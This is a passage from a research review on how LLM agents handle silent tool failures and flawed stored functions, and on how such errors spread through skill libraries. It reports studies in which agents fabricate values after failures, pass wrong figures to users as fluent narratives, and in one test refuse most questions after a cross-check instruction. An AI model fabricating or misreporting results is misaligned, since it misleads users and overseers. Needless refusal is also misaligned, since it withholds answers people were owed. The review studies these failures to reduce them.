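Suppose that 2% of calls to a stored function return a wrong value. If a faulty call is just as likely as a correct one to return a particular value, the chance of an error is still 2% after the agent sees that value. If the agent knows that monthly revenue is usually between 100,000 and 130,000, it might judge 270,000 to be 20 times as likely from a faulty call as from a correct one, which raises the chance of an error to about 29%. An agent that has never seen the company's revenue has no such reason to be suspicious. It could open the file and check, but then it would be redoing work that the stored function was supposed to save.

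Most studies of how agents react to faults put the faults in tools that the researchers supply, so the results apply to stored functions only by analogy. An agent can often read a stored function's code, but it usually can't read the code of an outside service. On the other hand, some experiments use a fault that goes away on the next call, while a flawed stored function usually returns the same wrong value each time.

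### Faulty calculators

An early experiment by Sun and colleagues used 300 arithmetic problems, such as 9 × (20 + 7), and a broken calculator. The calculator's answer had a changed digit, extra or missing digits, or the wrong sign. The five models, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, often copied the wrong answer and made up a justification for it. Their accuracy was as much as 47% lower than with no calculator.

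A short warning that the tool could be wrong helped the weaker models most. When GPT-3.5 wrote out its reasoning, the warning raised its accuracy from 46% to 81%, while GPT-4 improved only from 86% to 89%. Models also did better when they only had to accept or reject the calculator's answer.

The models were more likely to reject an answer when more of its characters had changed, even if the numerical error was small. They rejected far fewer wrong answers when the correct answer was above a million. They also caught more errors on problems they could solve themselves. This is discouraging for stored functions, because a model can estimate 9 × 27 without running code but can't estimate the total of a file it hasn't read.

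### Explicit errors and wrong values in the same tasks

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compared loud and silent failures on the same 24 tasks. The tasks took several steps in simulated systems, such as those for booking travel, trading shares and managing files. Three of the four faults (a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter) produced an error message. The fourth returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number that was off by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing. Each fault occurred at most once per trial, and later calls worked normally.

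Six models ran 1,920 trials, some without any fault. Another model, which was not told whether there had been a fault, read the tool's result and the agent's next message and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

| Result of the tool call | Trials analysed | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 936 | 91.3% |
| Well-formed wrong value | 374 | 58.8% |
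| Correct result | 306 | 26.8% |

The three kinds of error had almost identical rates, although each needs a different response. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error message and pay less attention to a result's content.

Without the last row, 58.8% would suggest that agents notice most wrong values. But agents also reported problems in 26.8% of the trials where the call had worked, so some of their reports about wrong values were probably false alarms that happened to be right. Let $r$ be the share of faulty results that agents report, $b$ the false-alarm rate, and $d$ the share of faults that they really notice. If false alarms are equally common among the faults they don't notice, then $r=d+(1-d)b$, and

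$$d=\frac{r-b}{1-b}.$$

This gives about 88% for explicit errors and 44% for wrong values. The estimate is rough, partly because Kraishan measured false alarms halfway through a run, while the wrong values tended to come earlier.

The six models formed three pairs, each with an ordinary model and a reasoning model from the same family. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before answering. Compared with the ordinary models, the reasoning models were 9.3 percentage points less likely to treat a fault as a problem but 10.4 points more likely to change their next action, and they recovered about as often. Kraishan suggests that extra reasoning helps a model think of another action more than it helps the model check a value.

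Three pairs are too few to establish this for reasoning models in general. The difference in noticing was clearest for Qwen, at 16.6 points, and weaker for Claude and DeepSeek. A model that noticed a fault but didn't mention it also counted as not noticing, so reasoning models could score lower if they mention fewer of their doubts in their replies.

Kraishan told two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected. This made no clear difference. The models treated 59.6% of wrong values as a problem with the instruction and 60.6% without it. The warning in the calculator experiment had worked much better, perhaps because those models had only one result to consider and were not in the middle of a longer plan.

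Kraishan measured recovery by checking whether a run left the simulated system in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model. Two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time. Runs with a wrong value matched a fault-free run 60.4% of the time, a difference within normal variation.

The wrong values may still have done harm. An agent can report a wrong number to the user and still leave the system in the right state. For example, telling a manager that March revenue was 270,000 changes no files, so this measure would count the run as a full recovery. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) found a similar problem using faults modelled on real incidents. Corrupted values spread in roughly a fifth of the runs where the researchers could track them, and about two-thirds of those runs still passed the task's own check.

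### Partial data

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, graded the agent's final answer instead. Their agents worked with real files, databases, a local web server and a shell. The researchers introduced nine types of fault into 30 tasks and tested four models, for 2,100 runs with a fault. Each run ended in a correct answer, an honest failure or a "fabrication", meaning a wrong or unsupported value that the agent stated as fact.

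Fabrications made up 5.5% of runs for DeepSeek-V4, the best model on this measure, and 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, the worst. The type of fault mattered more than the model:

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

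In one run with partial data, the tool returned only half of the rows. The agent added them up and reported total revenue "across all rows" of 32,000 dollars, when the correct total was 48,750. The word "fabrication" is misleading here, because the agent got its number by adding up the rows it had, without noticing that others were missing. The same thing would happen if a stored function returned three of four pages of sales.

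The 38.3% figure probably understates the danger of partial data. The fault had no effect on the result in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred, for instance because there was only one row to return.

In a separate test, Kaynar and colleagues varied only what the tool returned, keeping the tool and the point of failure the same. Agents fabricated an answer in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned incomplete data, 19.8% when it returned a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when it returned a message that the data was unavailable.

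The researchers call the underlying behaviour "silent ingestion", meaning that the agent immediately accepts bad data and bases its answer on it. In 91% of the runs with partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the faulty call at most once. A prompt that told agents to report missing data and never make up values reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% overall. But it didn't help with partial data, where the rate went from 38% to 40%, presumably because agents can't report a gap they haven't noticed.

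Stopping the models from writing out their reasoning raised fabrication from 17.3% to 25.6%, and from 38% to 52% with partial data. This seems to conflict with Kraishan's result, but Kaynar and colleagues compared the same models with and without written reasoning, while Kraishan's ordinary models could also write out some of their thoughts. Both results would make sense if a little reasoning helps an agent question a value and longer reasoning adds nothing.

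### Marking a result as failed

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) studied how much it matters whether a tool's response is marked as a failure. They made up 16 company systems and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for exact values from them, such as a bank account balance. The model had to call a tool, which never returned a usable value. The researchers counted an answer as dishonest if it stated a value without a warning or gave a false reason for refusing. In the main test, nearly all the dishonest answers stated a value.

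| What the tool returned | Status in the response | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|---|
| Server error or timeout | error | 0.0% |
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | ok | 45.3% |
| Unreadable text, such as "#Zx!!" | ok | 23.3% |
| Outdated information | ok | 18.6% |
| A response without the necessary field | ok | 14.0% |
| No data | ok | 8.1% |
| A response that ended before the value | ok | 3.5% |

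The highest rates of dishonest answers depend partly on the definition, which counts an answer such as "the balance is #Zx!!" as dishonest although few users would believe it. The fairest way to test the effect of the status is to compare an error with an "ok" response that has no data, since neither contains anything to repeat. The rates were 0.0% for the error and 8.1% for the empty "ok" response, though the second is based on only 7 of 86 answers.

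Cut-off responses were the least harmful in the experiment by Sethi and colleagues, whereas partial data was the most harmful in the one by Kaynar and colleagues. The results probably differ because Sethi and colleagues cut the response off before the requested value, which made the gap easy to see. By contrast, an agent can still calculate a total from a sales table with half its rows missing.

One addition to the prompt cut the overall rate of dishonest answers from 14.10% to 0.87%. The model had to begin its response with either `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED`, and the prompt listed what counts as a failure. An instruction to verify the result, without a set way to declare failure, reduced the rate only to 6.54%. Sethi and colleagues conclude that models need an explicit alternative to answering. None of the nine agent frameworks they examined included instructions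 for what the model should do when a tool fails.

Every result in this test was unusable, so the experiment can't show how often the instruction would make a model reject good data. The failures were also visible on a close reading of the response, whereas a model that received 270,000 from `monthly_revenue` would have no reason to write `FAILED`. The effect that Sethi and colleagues found could still help when a function detects and marks its own failure, but not when it returns a fallback value such as 0.0.

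### Silent failures in real tools

Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, looked for existing faults in 15 scientific resources that agents can use through ToolUniverse, a collection of research tools. A model read the documentation and suggested possible problems, an agent ran test queries, and two of the researchers checked the results by hand. They confirmed 91 silent failures in 198 test cases.

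Most of the failures happened before the agent received the result. The researchers traced 52 to the resource's API, the interface through which programs request data, and 25 to the wrapper, the code that connects ToolUniverse to that API. Missing data was the most common problem. For example, a search of EMDB, an archive of more than 61,000 molecular structures, returns at most 1,000 rows, which an agent could easily present as the complete set.

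Sometimes the data was correct and the agent misread it. ChIP-Atlas, a database about gene regulation, reports how strong the evidence for a finding is by using the score

$$s=-10\log_{10}q,$$

where $q$ is a measure of statistical significance, and smaller values mean stronger evidence. A score of 500 therefore means that $q=10^{-50}$, but the agent took it for a count. An agent could misread a stored function's output in the same way if the description left out the unit or scale.

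The agent generally told the user about loud failures, such as a service that was down, but often didn't mention silent ones. Singh and colleagues don't report rates for this. The figure of 91 out of 198 also doesn't measure how common silent failures are, because the researchers chose test cases where they already suspected a problem.

In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) deliberately put small mistakes in requests to 15 public research services. Eleven of the services returned a normal-looking but wrong result for at least one mistake. When a request to the chemistry database ChEMBL contained a misnamed filter, the database ignored it and reported 2,921,148 matches instead of 4,225.

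### Newer models

Many of the models in these experiments were small or old, but newer ones have the same weakness. In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested ten recent models on online-shopping tasks. Each model took over from the same 167 recorded starting points, where the latest tool result was correct, wrong but plausible, or an explicit failure. To count as noticing a problem, an agent had to identify it and act on it.

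| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Range for all ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success after a correct value | 76.5% | 71.6% | 71.6–82.7% |
| Success after an explicit failure | 50.7% | 52.6% | 50.7–56.4% |
| Success after a wrong value | 40.3% | 36.3% | 27.7–40.3% |
| Noticed an explicit failure | 57.9% | 59.4% | 46.8–59.4% |
| Noticed a wrong value | 33.6% | 28.0% | 20.8–33.6% |

Agents noticed 34% of the numbers that had moved into a neighbouring range, but 10% to 12% of wrong categories. A wrong category can look normal on its own. For example, "blockchain" seems a reasonable interest for a shopper unless the agent knows that this shopper mainly watches local football.

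Agents that noticed a wrong value often still failed to complete the task. The most direct way to get the correct value was to call the original tool again. Among the agents that noticed, the completion rate was 65.5% for those that called the tool again and 38.7% for those that didn't. Calling a flawed stored function again would rarely help.

Dip and colleagues had agents count how many of 400 records met two or three conditions, using a service that sometimes ignored a condition or made a similar mistake. Of the three versions of GPT-5.6 they tested, Sol reported a wrong count in 89.4% of the runs where the service made a mistake, Terra in 62.3% and Luna in 59.0%. Seven models with publicly available weights averaged 74.0%.

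The agents saw only the count and couldn't read the records, so they had little reason to be suspicious. But they could have checked the count with further queries. If $N(A)$ is the number of records that meet condition $A$, then

$$N(A\text{ and }B)+N(A\text{ and not }B)=N(A).$$

If the catalog contains 90 tumour samples and the service ignores any second condition, it will report 90 tumour samples that passed quality control and 90 that didn't, which can't both be right. When told to compare counts this way, the GPT-5.6 models gave wrong counts in only about 4.5% of runs with a fault. But their accuracy in runs without a fault fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because they refused to answer most questions.

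The researchers also had the surrounding software run the check and warn the agent when it failed. The warning reduced wrong answers to 11.3% for Sol, but Terra still gave a wrong count in 53.9% of runs and Luna in 63.2%. With a warning, 70.1% of the seven other models' answers were still wrong. Telling those models that they could also answer "cannot be determined" cut this to 18.2%, which fits the finding by Sethi and colleagues that models need an explicit alternative. Failing to notice the problem therefore explains only some of the wrong answers that Dip and colleagues observed.

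More capable models aren't reliably more sceptical. Claude Opus 4.8 was the best of the ten models at noticing wrong values, but GPT-5.6 Sol made more errors without a warning than the other two models in its family. In *When the Tool Decides* (2026), agents could consult a trained prediction program, and those with stronger models adopted its output more completely, even though they had better alternatives.

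### The costs of a crash

A crash can do more damage than a wrong value when nobody is there to fix it. If an agent is preparing 40 reports overnight and its script stops at the third because one minor figure is missing, the company may have only two reports in the morning. In Kraishan's experiment, the fault that clearly reduced recovery was easy to notice. When a tool disappeared, only 39.9% of runs ended in the expected state.

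Agents in the experiment by Kaynar and colleagues also gave far fewer correct answers after a denial of permission (6.6%) than after partial data (39.5%). Whether that is worse depends on the cost of each outcome. Let $W$ be the cost of a wrong answer and $H$ the cost of an honest failure. On these figures, a denial of permission is the less costly fault if

$$0.153W+0.781H<0.383W+0.222H,$$

which means that a wrong answer must cost more than about 2.4 times as much as no answer. The comparison is only illustrative, because the two faults did not always affect the same tasks.

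In the more controlled test, where only the tool's response changed, agents answered correctly 60.5% of the time when told clearly that the data was unavailable, compared with 42.0% when given partial data. An agent told that data is missing can look for it elsewhere, and can sometimes repair the fault. When agents were allowed to change file permissions, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers after a denial rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, although Llama-3.1-8B reached only 4.2%.

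A clear error doesn't guarantee an honest answer either. Agents fabricated a result in 15.3% of the runs where they were denied permission. Sethi and colleagues saw no dishonest answers after an error in their main test, but their questions asked for a single value. The longer tasks gave agents other data they could use to construct an answer. In the controlled test, DeepSeek-V4 never fabricated an answer after an explicit denial, while Llama-3.1-8B did so in 33% of runs.

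This also happens outside the laboratory. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal-assistant system that ran about 40 scheduled jobs. In some incidents, the language model turned an error into fluent, believable text and sent it to the user. So even when a stored function raises an error, the user may still receive a plausible wrong answer.

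## How one flawed function affects many later tasks

A mistake in a stored function can affect every later task that uses the function, while a mistake in code that an agent uses once and discards usually affects one answer. Suppose again that the sales file covers both 2025 and 2026, so `monthly_revenue(3)` returns 270,000 instead of the 150,000 the company took in March 2026. One agent puts the 270,000 in a sales report, and another uses it to set next year's budget.

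Agents use stored material outside the task that produced it. *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (2026) describes an agent that operates desktop programs. The paper reports that a substantial share of the procedures this agent looked up came from other tasks, but adds that looking up a procedure doesn't mean following it. An agent has less freedom with a function, because once the agent calls it, the code determines the result.

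### Functions that call the flawed function

An agent may also store a new function that relies on the old one:

```python
def quarterly_revenue(quarter):
    first = 3 * quarter - 2
    return sum(monthly_revenue(m) for m in range(first, first + 3))
```

If the company took 330,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and 410,000 in the first quarter of 2026, `quarterly_revenue(1)` returns 740,000. A third function might compare this with the 330,000 in last year's report and calculate growth of 124% instead of the correct 24%. The monthly total was 1.8 times the correct figure, but the growth rate is about five times the correct rate.

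Other calculations can nearly cancel the error. A function that computes March's share of the quarter's revenue would return 270,000/740,000, or 36.5%, instead of the correct 36.6%. An agent that tested this function would find nothing wrong with it or with `monthly_revenue`.

Some recent systems build libraries in layers. *RoboRSI* (2026) describes a system for household robots in which "base skills" handle perception and movement, "atomic skills" call them to reach a single goal, and "compound skills" combine stable sequences of skills. Several branches can share a skill, so a fault in a skill that locates objects could affect many others. But each atomic skill has a postcondition, something that must be true after it runs. A robot can check visually whether a cup is in the sink, but an agent can't check a revenue total that way.

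Song, Pu and Zhao (2026), in *SkillOps*, give each skill $s$ a risk score that depends partly on the skills that supply its input:

$$R_{\text{new}}(s)=(1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{local}}(s)+\alpha\max_{s'}R(s')$$

Here $R_{\text{local}}(s)$ is the skill's own risk, $s'$ ranges over its suppliers, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, `monthly_revenue` has a score of 0.8, and the other two functions each have a local risk of 0.1, then the score is 0.45 for the quarterly function and 0.275 for the growth function. The risk score falls with distance from the fault, whereas the error in the sales example grew.

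### Saved results and copied code

An agent can save a wrong result where later agents will find it, such as in a summary table or a note in its memory. Those agents then use that result without calling the function. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) gives the example of a database agent that builds an intermediate table and mistakenly includes deleted records. All the later analyses use that table, so their results are too high.

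Flawed code can also spread when an agent copies it into new functions. Voyager, for instance, gives GPT-4 five stored functions to refer to when GPT-4 writes a new one. An agent that used `monthly_revenue` as an example could copy the line that selects rows by month but ignores the year.

If someone then deletes `monthly_revenue`, the next call to `quarterly_revenue` stops with an error, because Python can't find the function it needs. The summary table and the copied code still give wrong results with no error.

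### How a flawed function gains a good record

A library with a size limit has to drop some functions, and many systems base the choice on past use. TroVE deletes functions that agents rarely call, and *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) describes a library that drops its least-used skills when it is full. Such a library can therefore keep a popular flawed function and delete a correct alternative that few agents have tried.

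Other systems also consider whether tasks succeeded. *Selm* (2026) includes "upvote" and "downvote" operations that change the confidence score of a skill. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, test a system that scores each skill by

$$\text{score}=\frac{n_{\text{success}}}{n_{\text{used}}+0.001}\times\log(1+n_{\text{used}}),$$

where $n_{\text{used}}$ is the number of tasks in which the agent received the skill and $n_{\text{success}}$ is the number of those tasks that succeeded. The system periodically deletes the skills with the lowest scores.

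Suppose a library of functions uses this formula. Agents have used a flawed function in 50 tasks. It returned a wrong result in 10 of them, and the agents noticed three of those errors. If the system counts the other 47 tasks as successes, the flawed function scores 3.70. A correct replacement that has succeeded in all three of its tasks scores only 1.39. Even if the system counted all 10 errors, the flawed function would still score 3.15, because the formula rewards frequent use.

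A function's good record can also come mostly from runs before the data changed. If `monthly_revenue` gave 100 correct results in 2025 and 20 wrong ones in 2026, and agents noticed only six of the wrong ones, its recorded success rate is still 95%. *SkillForge* (2026) uses the term "delayed obsolescence" for skills that were once useful and later get in the way.

The system in *SkillForge* gives the same reward to all the skills that an agent retrieved for a task, so a bad skill can get credit for the work of good ones. This mattered little in its tests, where a more careful method that measured the effect of leaving out each skill agreed with 93% of the decisions about which skills to retire. But both methods depend on a correct judgment of whether the task succeeded, and a silent failure can make a failed task look like a success.

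Apparent success can prevent a fault from being fixed. In *SkillClaw* (2026), a model revises shared skills after studying past sessions, and the successful sessions determine which parts of a skill the model must not change. If the reports based on `monthly_revenue` looked successful, the line that ignores the year could become one of those parts.

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy suggest watching for a "reuse trap", in which agents reuse functions more often but a smaller share of that reuse occurs in successful tasks. This pattern would reveal a flawed function only if the checks on the tasks that use it detected its errors.

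### An illustrative model

A simple model with made-up numbers shows how the count of wrong results depends on what happens after an agent notices one.

Suppose agents call a flawed function up to $N$ times. A share $q$ of the calls break the function's assumptions and return a wrong result, and the calling agent notices each wrong result with probability $d$. When an agent first notices one, someone removes the function from the library.

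Each call leads to removal with probability $qd$, so the function is still in the library for call $k$ with probability $(1-qd)^{k-1}$. If it is, the call returns a wrong result that the agent doesn't notice with probability $q(1-d)$. The expected number of unnoticed wrong results is therefore

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}q(1-d)(1-qd)^{k-1}=\frac{1-d}{d}\Big(1-(1-qd)^N\Big).$$

If agents notice errors but leave the function in the library, the expected number is $Nq(1-d)$. An agent that doubts the 270,000 could easily open the file, calculate the correct total and finish its own report without telling anyone. Song and colleagues point out that repairing one task this way leaves the fault in place for the next.

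With 250 calls, of which 20% break the function's assumptions, the model gives these expected numbers of unnoticed wrong results:

| Chance of noticing a wrong result ($d$) | Function removed after the first noticed error | Function left in the library |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17 | 47.5 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 35 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 5 |

Raising the chance of noticing each error from 5% to 30% reduces unnoticed errors by 87% if someone removes the function once they notice an error, but by only 26% if the function stays in use.

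Few functions would be called 250 times. The agent in *CUAWright*, for example, never reran most of its saved files. But TEAL's agent used its catalog tool in every test task, so a popular function at a busy company could plausibly reach that number.

A flaw that rarely affects results can eventually cause as many errors as one that often does, because agents also take longer to notice an error. If only 2% of calls break the function's assumptions and $d$ is 5%, the expected number of unnoticed errors is about 4 after 250 calls and about 17 after 2,500.

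The model's weakest assumption is that every error is equally easy to notice. Suppose instead that agents never notice errors from half of the flawed functions and notice 60% of errors from the other half. The average detection rate is still 30%, but the expected number of unnoticed errors per flawed function rises from 2.3 to about 25, because nobody removes the functions in the first half. An average detection rate from an experiment could therefore make a library seem much safer than it is.

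### Scattered and repeated errors

Suppose that agents instead write new code for each of the 250 tasks, and that 5% of the programs return a wrong result. The expected number of errors is 12.5, and agents miss about 11.9 of them if $d$ is 5%.

A stored function may of course have no flaw. If it has a 30% chance of being flawed in the way described above and otherwise always gives the right answer, the expected number of unnoticed errors is only about 5. But the errors are distributed very differently:

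| | New code for each task | One stored function |
|---|---|---|
| Expected unnoticed errors | 11.9 | 5.2 |
| Chance of no unnoticed errors | About 1 in 190,000 | 71.5% |
| Chance of 20 or more | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Chance of 30 or more | About 4 in a million | 6.4% |

The stored function usually causes no unnoticed errors, but it is much more likely than new code to cause many. Its lower average depends on someone removing the function if it is flawed. If agents leave a flawed function in the library, the expected number of unnoticed errors rises to 14.3, which is higher than for new code.

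A company with 100 such functions would have about 30 flawed ones, so its overall number of errors would be closer to the average. But each flawed function's errors would still be concentrated in one subject, such as revenue, and would often be in the same direction. If separate programs calculate the revenue for each month, some results may be too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel out in the annual total. By contrast, `monthly_revenue` makes every month too high when the file contains two full years.

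Repeated errors also undermine the common practice of checking a number against a second source. Suppose a manager finds the same March revenue in a sales report and in a budget. If both numbers came from `monthly_revenue`, they would match even if they were wrong, so the match isn't evidence that they are correct.

Agreement between two separately written programs is stronger evidence of a correct result, although the programs may not be fully independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many models' answers to test questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one dataset and 60% on another. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often.

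Suppose that each program is wrong 5% of the time and that two wrong results match 42% of the time. If the programs fail independently, the chance that a result on which they agree is wrong is

$$\frac{0.05^2\times0.42}{0.95^2+0.05^2\times0.42}\approx0.1\%.$$

If they always fail on the same tasks, the chance is about 2%, still lower than the original 5%. But this calculation would not apply if a model made the same wrong assumption every time it wrote the code. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested four models on 46 difficult science questions, and all four gave wrong answers to six of them. The paper warns that agreement between models from different companies isn't itself evidence that they are right.

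A flawed shared function can also distort a vote like TroVE's, in which five of the fifteen solutions import functions from the library. If all five call `monthly_revenue` and return the same wrong answer, 270,000, that answer can win when the other ten solutions give several different answers.

### Experiments on stored experience

The closest long-running experiments concern agents that store records of past tasks and use them as examples, not agents that call stored functions. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three agents that reuse records this way, running mostly on the small model GPT-4o-mini.

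One of them, AgentDriver, plans a car's path for the next few seconds. In each of 2,000 traffic situations, it looked up the most similar situation in its memory and used the stored path as an example. A plan counted as a success if it was close enough to the correct path. EHRAgent answers questions about hospital records by writing code. For each of about 2,400 questions, it received four earlier questions together with the code it had used for them. The memories started with 180 and 100 records, and the researchers compared four rules for adding more:

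| What the agent added to its memory | AgentDriver success | EHRAgent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.5% | 16.9% |
| Every completed task | 32.5% | 13.0% |
| Tasks that a model judged successful | 37.0% | 31.4% |
| Tasks with a correct result | 50.9% | 38.9% |

Adding every task was worse than adding nothing. For AgentDriver, even when the model judged what to add, enough bad examples got in to do harm. The third agent, which identifies attacks on computer networks, showed the same pattern but with much smaller differences.

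To see whether errors in the memory were responsible, Xiong and colleagues repeated the AgentDriver test with examples from the same situations, but replaced the agent's planned paths with the correct ones. The agent did better, and its lead over the original grew over time under the two rules that let in the most errors. This is good evidence that errors in the examples cause errors in the agent's later plans.

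This result is weaker evidence that errors multiply. The memory began with correct paths, so the agent's own plans would have made up a larger share of the examples as the memory grew. That alone could have widened the gap, even if no error passed through several generations of records.

The researchers also tried deleting records that had often preceded poor results. Deletion raised EHRAgent's accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7% when they judged results against the correct answers, but reduced the network agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1% when a model judged the results. This supports the concern about success records for functions, since a system that misjudges results can delete useful entries and keep harmful ones.

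Wang and colleagues describe a cycle they call "error reproduction" in agents that turn their experience into written rules and skills. A wrong rule leads an agent to take a wrong action, the record of that task goes into memory, and the agent later derives the same wrong rule from the record. Deleting the original rule doesn't remove the record or any rules derived from it.

Their alternative, Anti-Persistence, keeps the records but writes new guidance for each task when it is needed, then discards it. They compared this with a version that stored the guidance for later tasks:

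| Model and test | Success when guidance is discarded | Success when guidance is stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household tasks | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, online shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household tasks | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, online shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Storing the guidance reduced success in all four cases, but the comparison doesn't show that wrong rules were the cause. Correct advice can also reduce success if it doesn't fit the new task.

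The evidence for the cycle is weaker. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule if tasks that used it succeeded less often than tasks that didn't. In most of the six settings they examined, rules derived from records that involved flagged rules were more likely to be flagged too, by up to 55 percentage points. But hard tasks could produce this pattern without an error passing from one rule to the next, and Wang and colleagues don't report how many rules were in each group.

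A smaller experiment tested wrong content directly. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of skills, one with a correct rule and one with an incorrect rule, for 30 tasks involving everyday apps. Qwen3-Coder-Next completed 40% of the tasks with the correct skills, 20% with the incorrect ones and 23% with none. It completed only about one fewer task with the incorrect skills than with no skills, perhaps because it ignored some of the bad advice.

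### What these experiments imply for functions

A stored function runs the same code every time, so it should repeat its errors more exactly than an example or a written rule would. But repairing the function corrects all its future calls, whereas a wrong example may have influenced many other records. The cycle that Wang and colleagues describe applies most closely when agents write new functions by copying old ones.

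*SkillFlow* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes somewhat closer to this situation. Its agents worked through series of eight or nine related tasks and kept skills that could include scripts. After each task, the agents received feedback on what was missing or wrong and could revise their skills. Even so, the researchers list the reinforcement of faulty logic as a common problem.

Song and colleagues increased the size of a library from 200 to 2,000 skills while raising the share of degraded ones from 15% to 90%. The success rate of an agent that searched the library by keyword and meaning fell only from 43.4% to 35.9%. But the larger libraries still contained all 229 original skills, so the agent could still find a good one. Most of the faults were also problems such as duplicates and mismatched interfaces, so the small drop is weak evidence about the effect of functions that return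 believable wrong results.

None of these experiments measured how many wrong answers a single flawed function causes. EvolveTool-Bench does use real stored functions, and five of the 11 tasks in one session depended on decoding the same file format. But Kaliyev and Maryanskyy emptied the library after every session, and the One-Shot agents made only 54 reuse calls in 24 sessions, including calls to functions the researchers had supplied. To test this directly, researchers could put a function with a known silent flaw into a library, run several hundred tasks, and count the wrong answers, including those that came through newer functions and saved results.

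## Whether stored functions help or harm on balance

A library can cause some wrong answers and still be worth having if it helps agents with enough other tasks. Several studies test this by giving an agent the same questions with and without a library. Let $h$ be the number of questions that the agent gets right only with the library, $m$ the number it gets right only without it, and $n$ the total number of questions. The library then changes accuracy by

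$$\Delta=\frac{h-m}{n}.$$

If a function library corrects 20 of 100 answers and makes 15 correct ones wrong, accuracy rises by five points, but the score doesn't show the 15 new errors. Accuracy also counts a plausible wrong answer the same as a visible failure, so it can rise even while silent failures become more common.

### Office work

The experiment by Mak and colleagues comes closest to ordinary use. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did the same workplace tasks with a shell alone, and with a shell plus a folder of tools they had written during earlier tasks. The scores give partial credit for unfinished work:

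| Tasks | Model | Shell alone | Shell and saved tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software company | Opus 4.8 | 69.4% | 67.1% |
| Software company | GPT-5.5 | 67.1% | 66.4% |
| Banking, consulting and law | Opus 4.8 | 48.5% | 46.9% |
| Banking, consulting and law | GPT-5.5 | 44.6% | 45.9% |

Averaged over both models, the score with saved tools was 1.6 percentage points lower on the software-company tasks (95% confidence interval −3.6 to +0.3) and 0.2 points lower on the other tasks (−2.4 to +2.0). Neither difference is clear evidence of harm, but a large benefit is very unlikely.

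Faulty tools probably don't explain the 1.6-point loss, because on software-company tasks the agents lost an average of 0.6 points when they used a saved tool and 3.7 when they used none.

Saved tools also ran no more reliably than new code. For Opus, calls succeeded at almost the same rate either way. For GPT-5.5 on the banking, consulting and law tasks, 80.1% of calls to tools from earlier tasks succeeded, compared with 86.2% for new code. Most of that gap came from calls with rejected arguments, which fail visibly. But a call that silently returns a wrong result counts as a success.

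The agents relied heavily on a few tools. They used `extract_text.py` in 254 of the 960 runs on banking, consulting and law, and the next most popular tool in 133. These counts combine both models, and each model may have written its own `extract_text.py`. If `extract_text.py` silently dropped the footnotes from some documents, the error could affect up to about a quarter of the runs.

### Data lakes and science

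TEAL brought much larger gains on data lakes. Yang and colleagues tested it on two sets of questions, KramaBench and LakeQA, and limited how many steps the agent could take. With a limit of 15 steps, all four models improved:

| Model | KramaBench, without and with library | LakeQA, without and with library |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.2%, 72.5% | 35.8%, 57.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.4%, 75.6% | 50.0%, 55.0% |
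| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.5%, 63.7% | 24.2%, 50.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.7%, 69.8% | 55.8%, 60.4% |

One likely reason for the contrast with office work is that all the questions in a TEAL test concern the same collection of files, so one catalog can help with nearly all of them. The banking, consulting and law tasks were spread over 33 separate workspaces.

Stored functions can also prevent silent errors. One LakeQA question asked for the 2018 violent crime rate in Albany County, New York. With the library, Sonnet 5 found the right table and answered 359.8 in all three attempts. Without it, the model searched the files directly and chose the wrong crime table in two of three attempts. One of those two produced an equally believable answer of 421.8.

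The benefit was less dependable at higher limits of 20 to 30 steps, where the agent sometimes did worse with a library built under the same limit than with none. Libraries built under a tighter limit did better. On LakeQA with 30 steps, Sonnet 5 scored 59.6% without a library, 64.2% with one built at 30 steps and 68.3% with one built at 20. Yang and colleagues suggest that an agent short of steps fails in more obvious ways, which makes it easier to see which functions are useful.

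The system that Lu and colleagues built for scientific calculations also did well, answering 45% of questions correctly on SciBench, a set of college-level science problems. The same model scored 31% when it wrote a new program for each question, and the best competing tool-making system scored 37%. On SciEvo, Lu and colleagues' system scored 62% and the best competitor 56%, but they used their system to build SciEvo, so the comparison may favour it.

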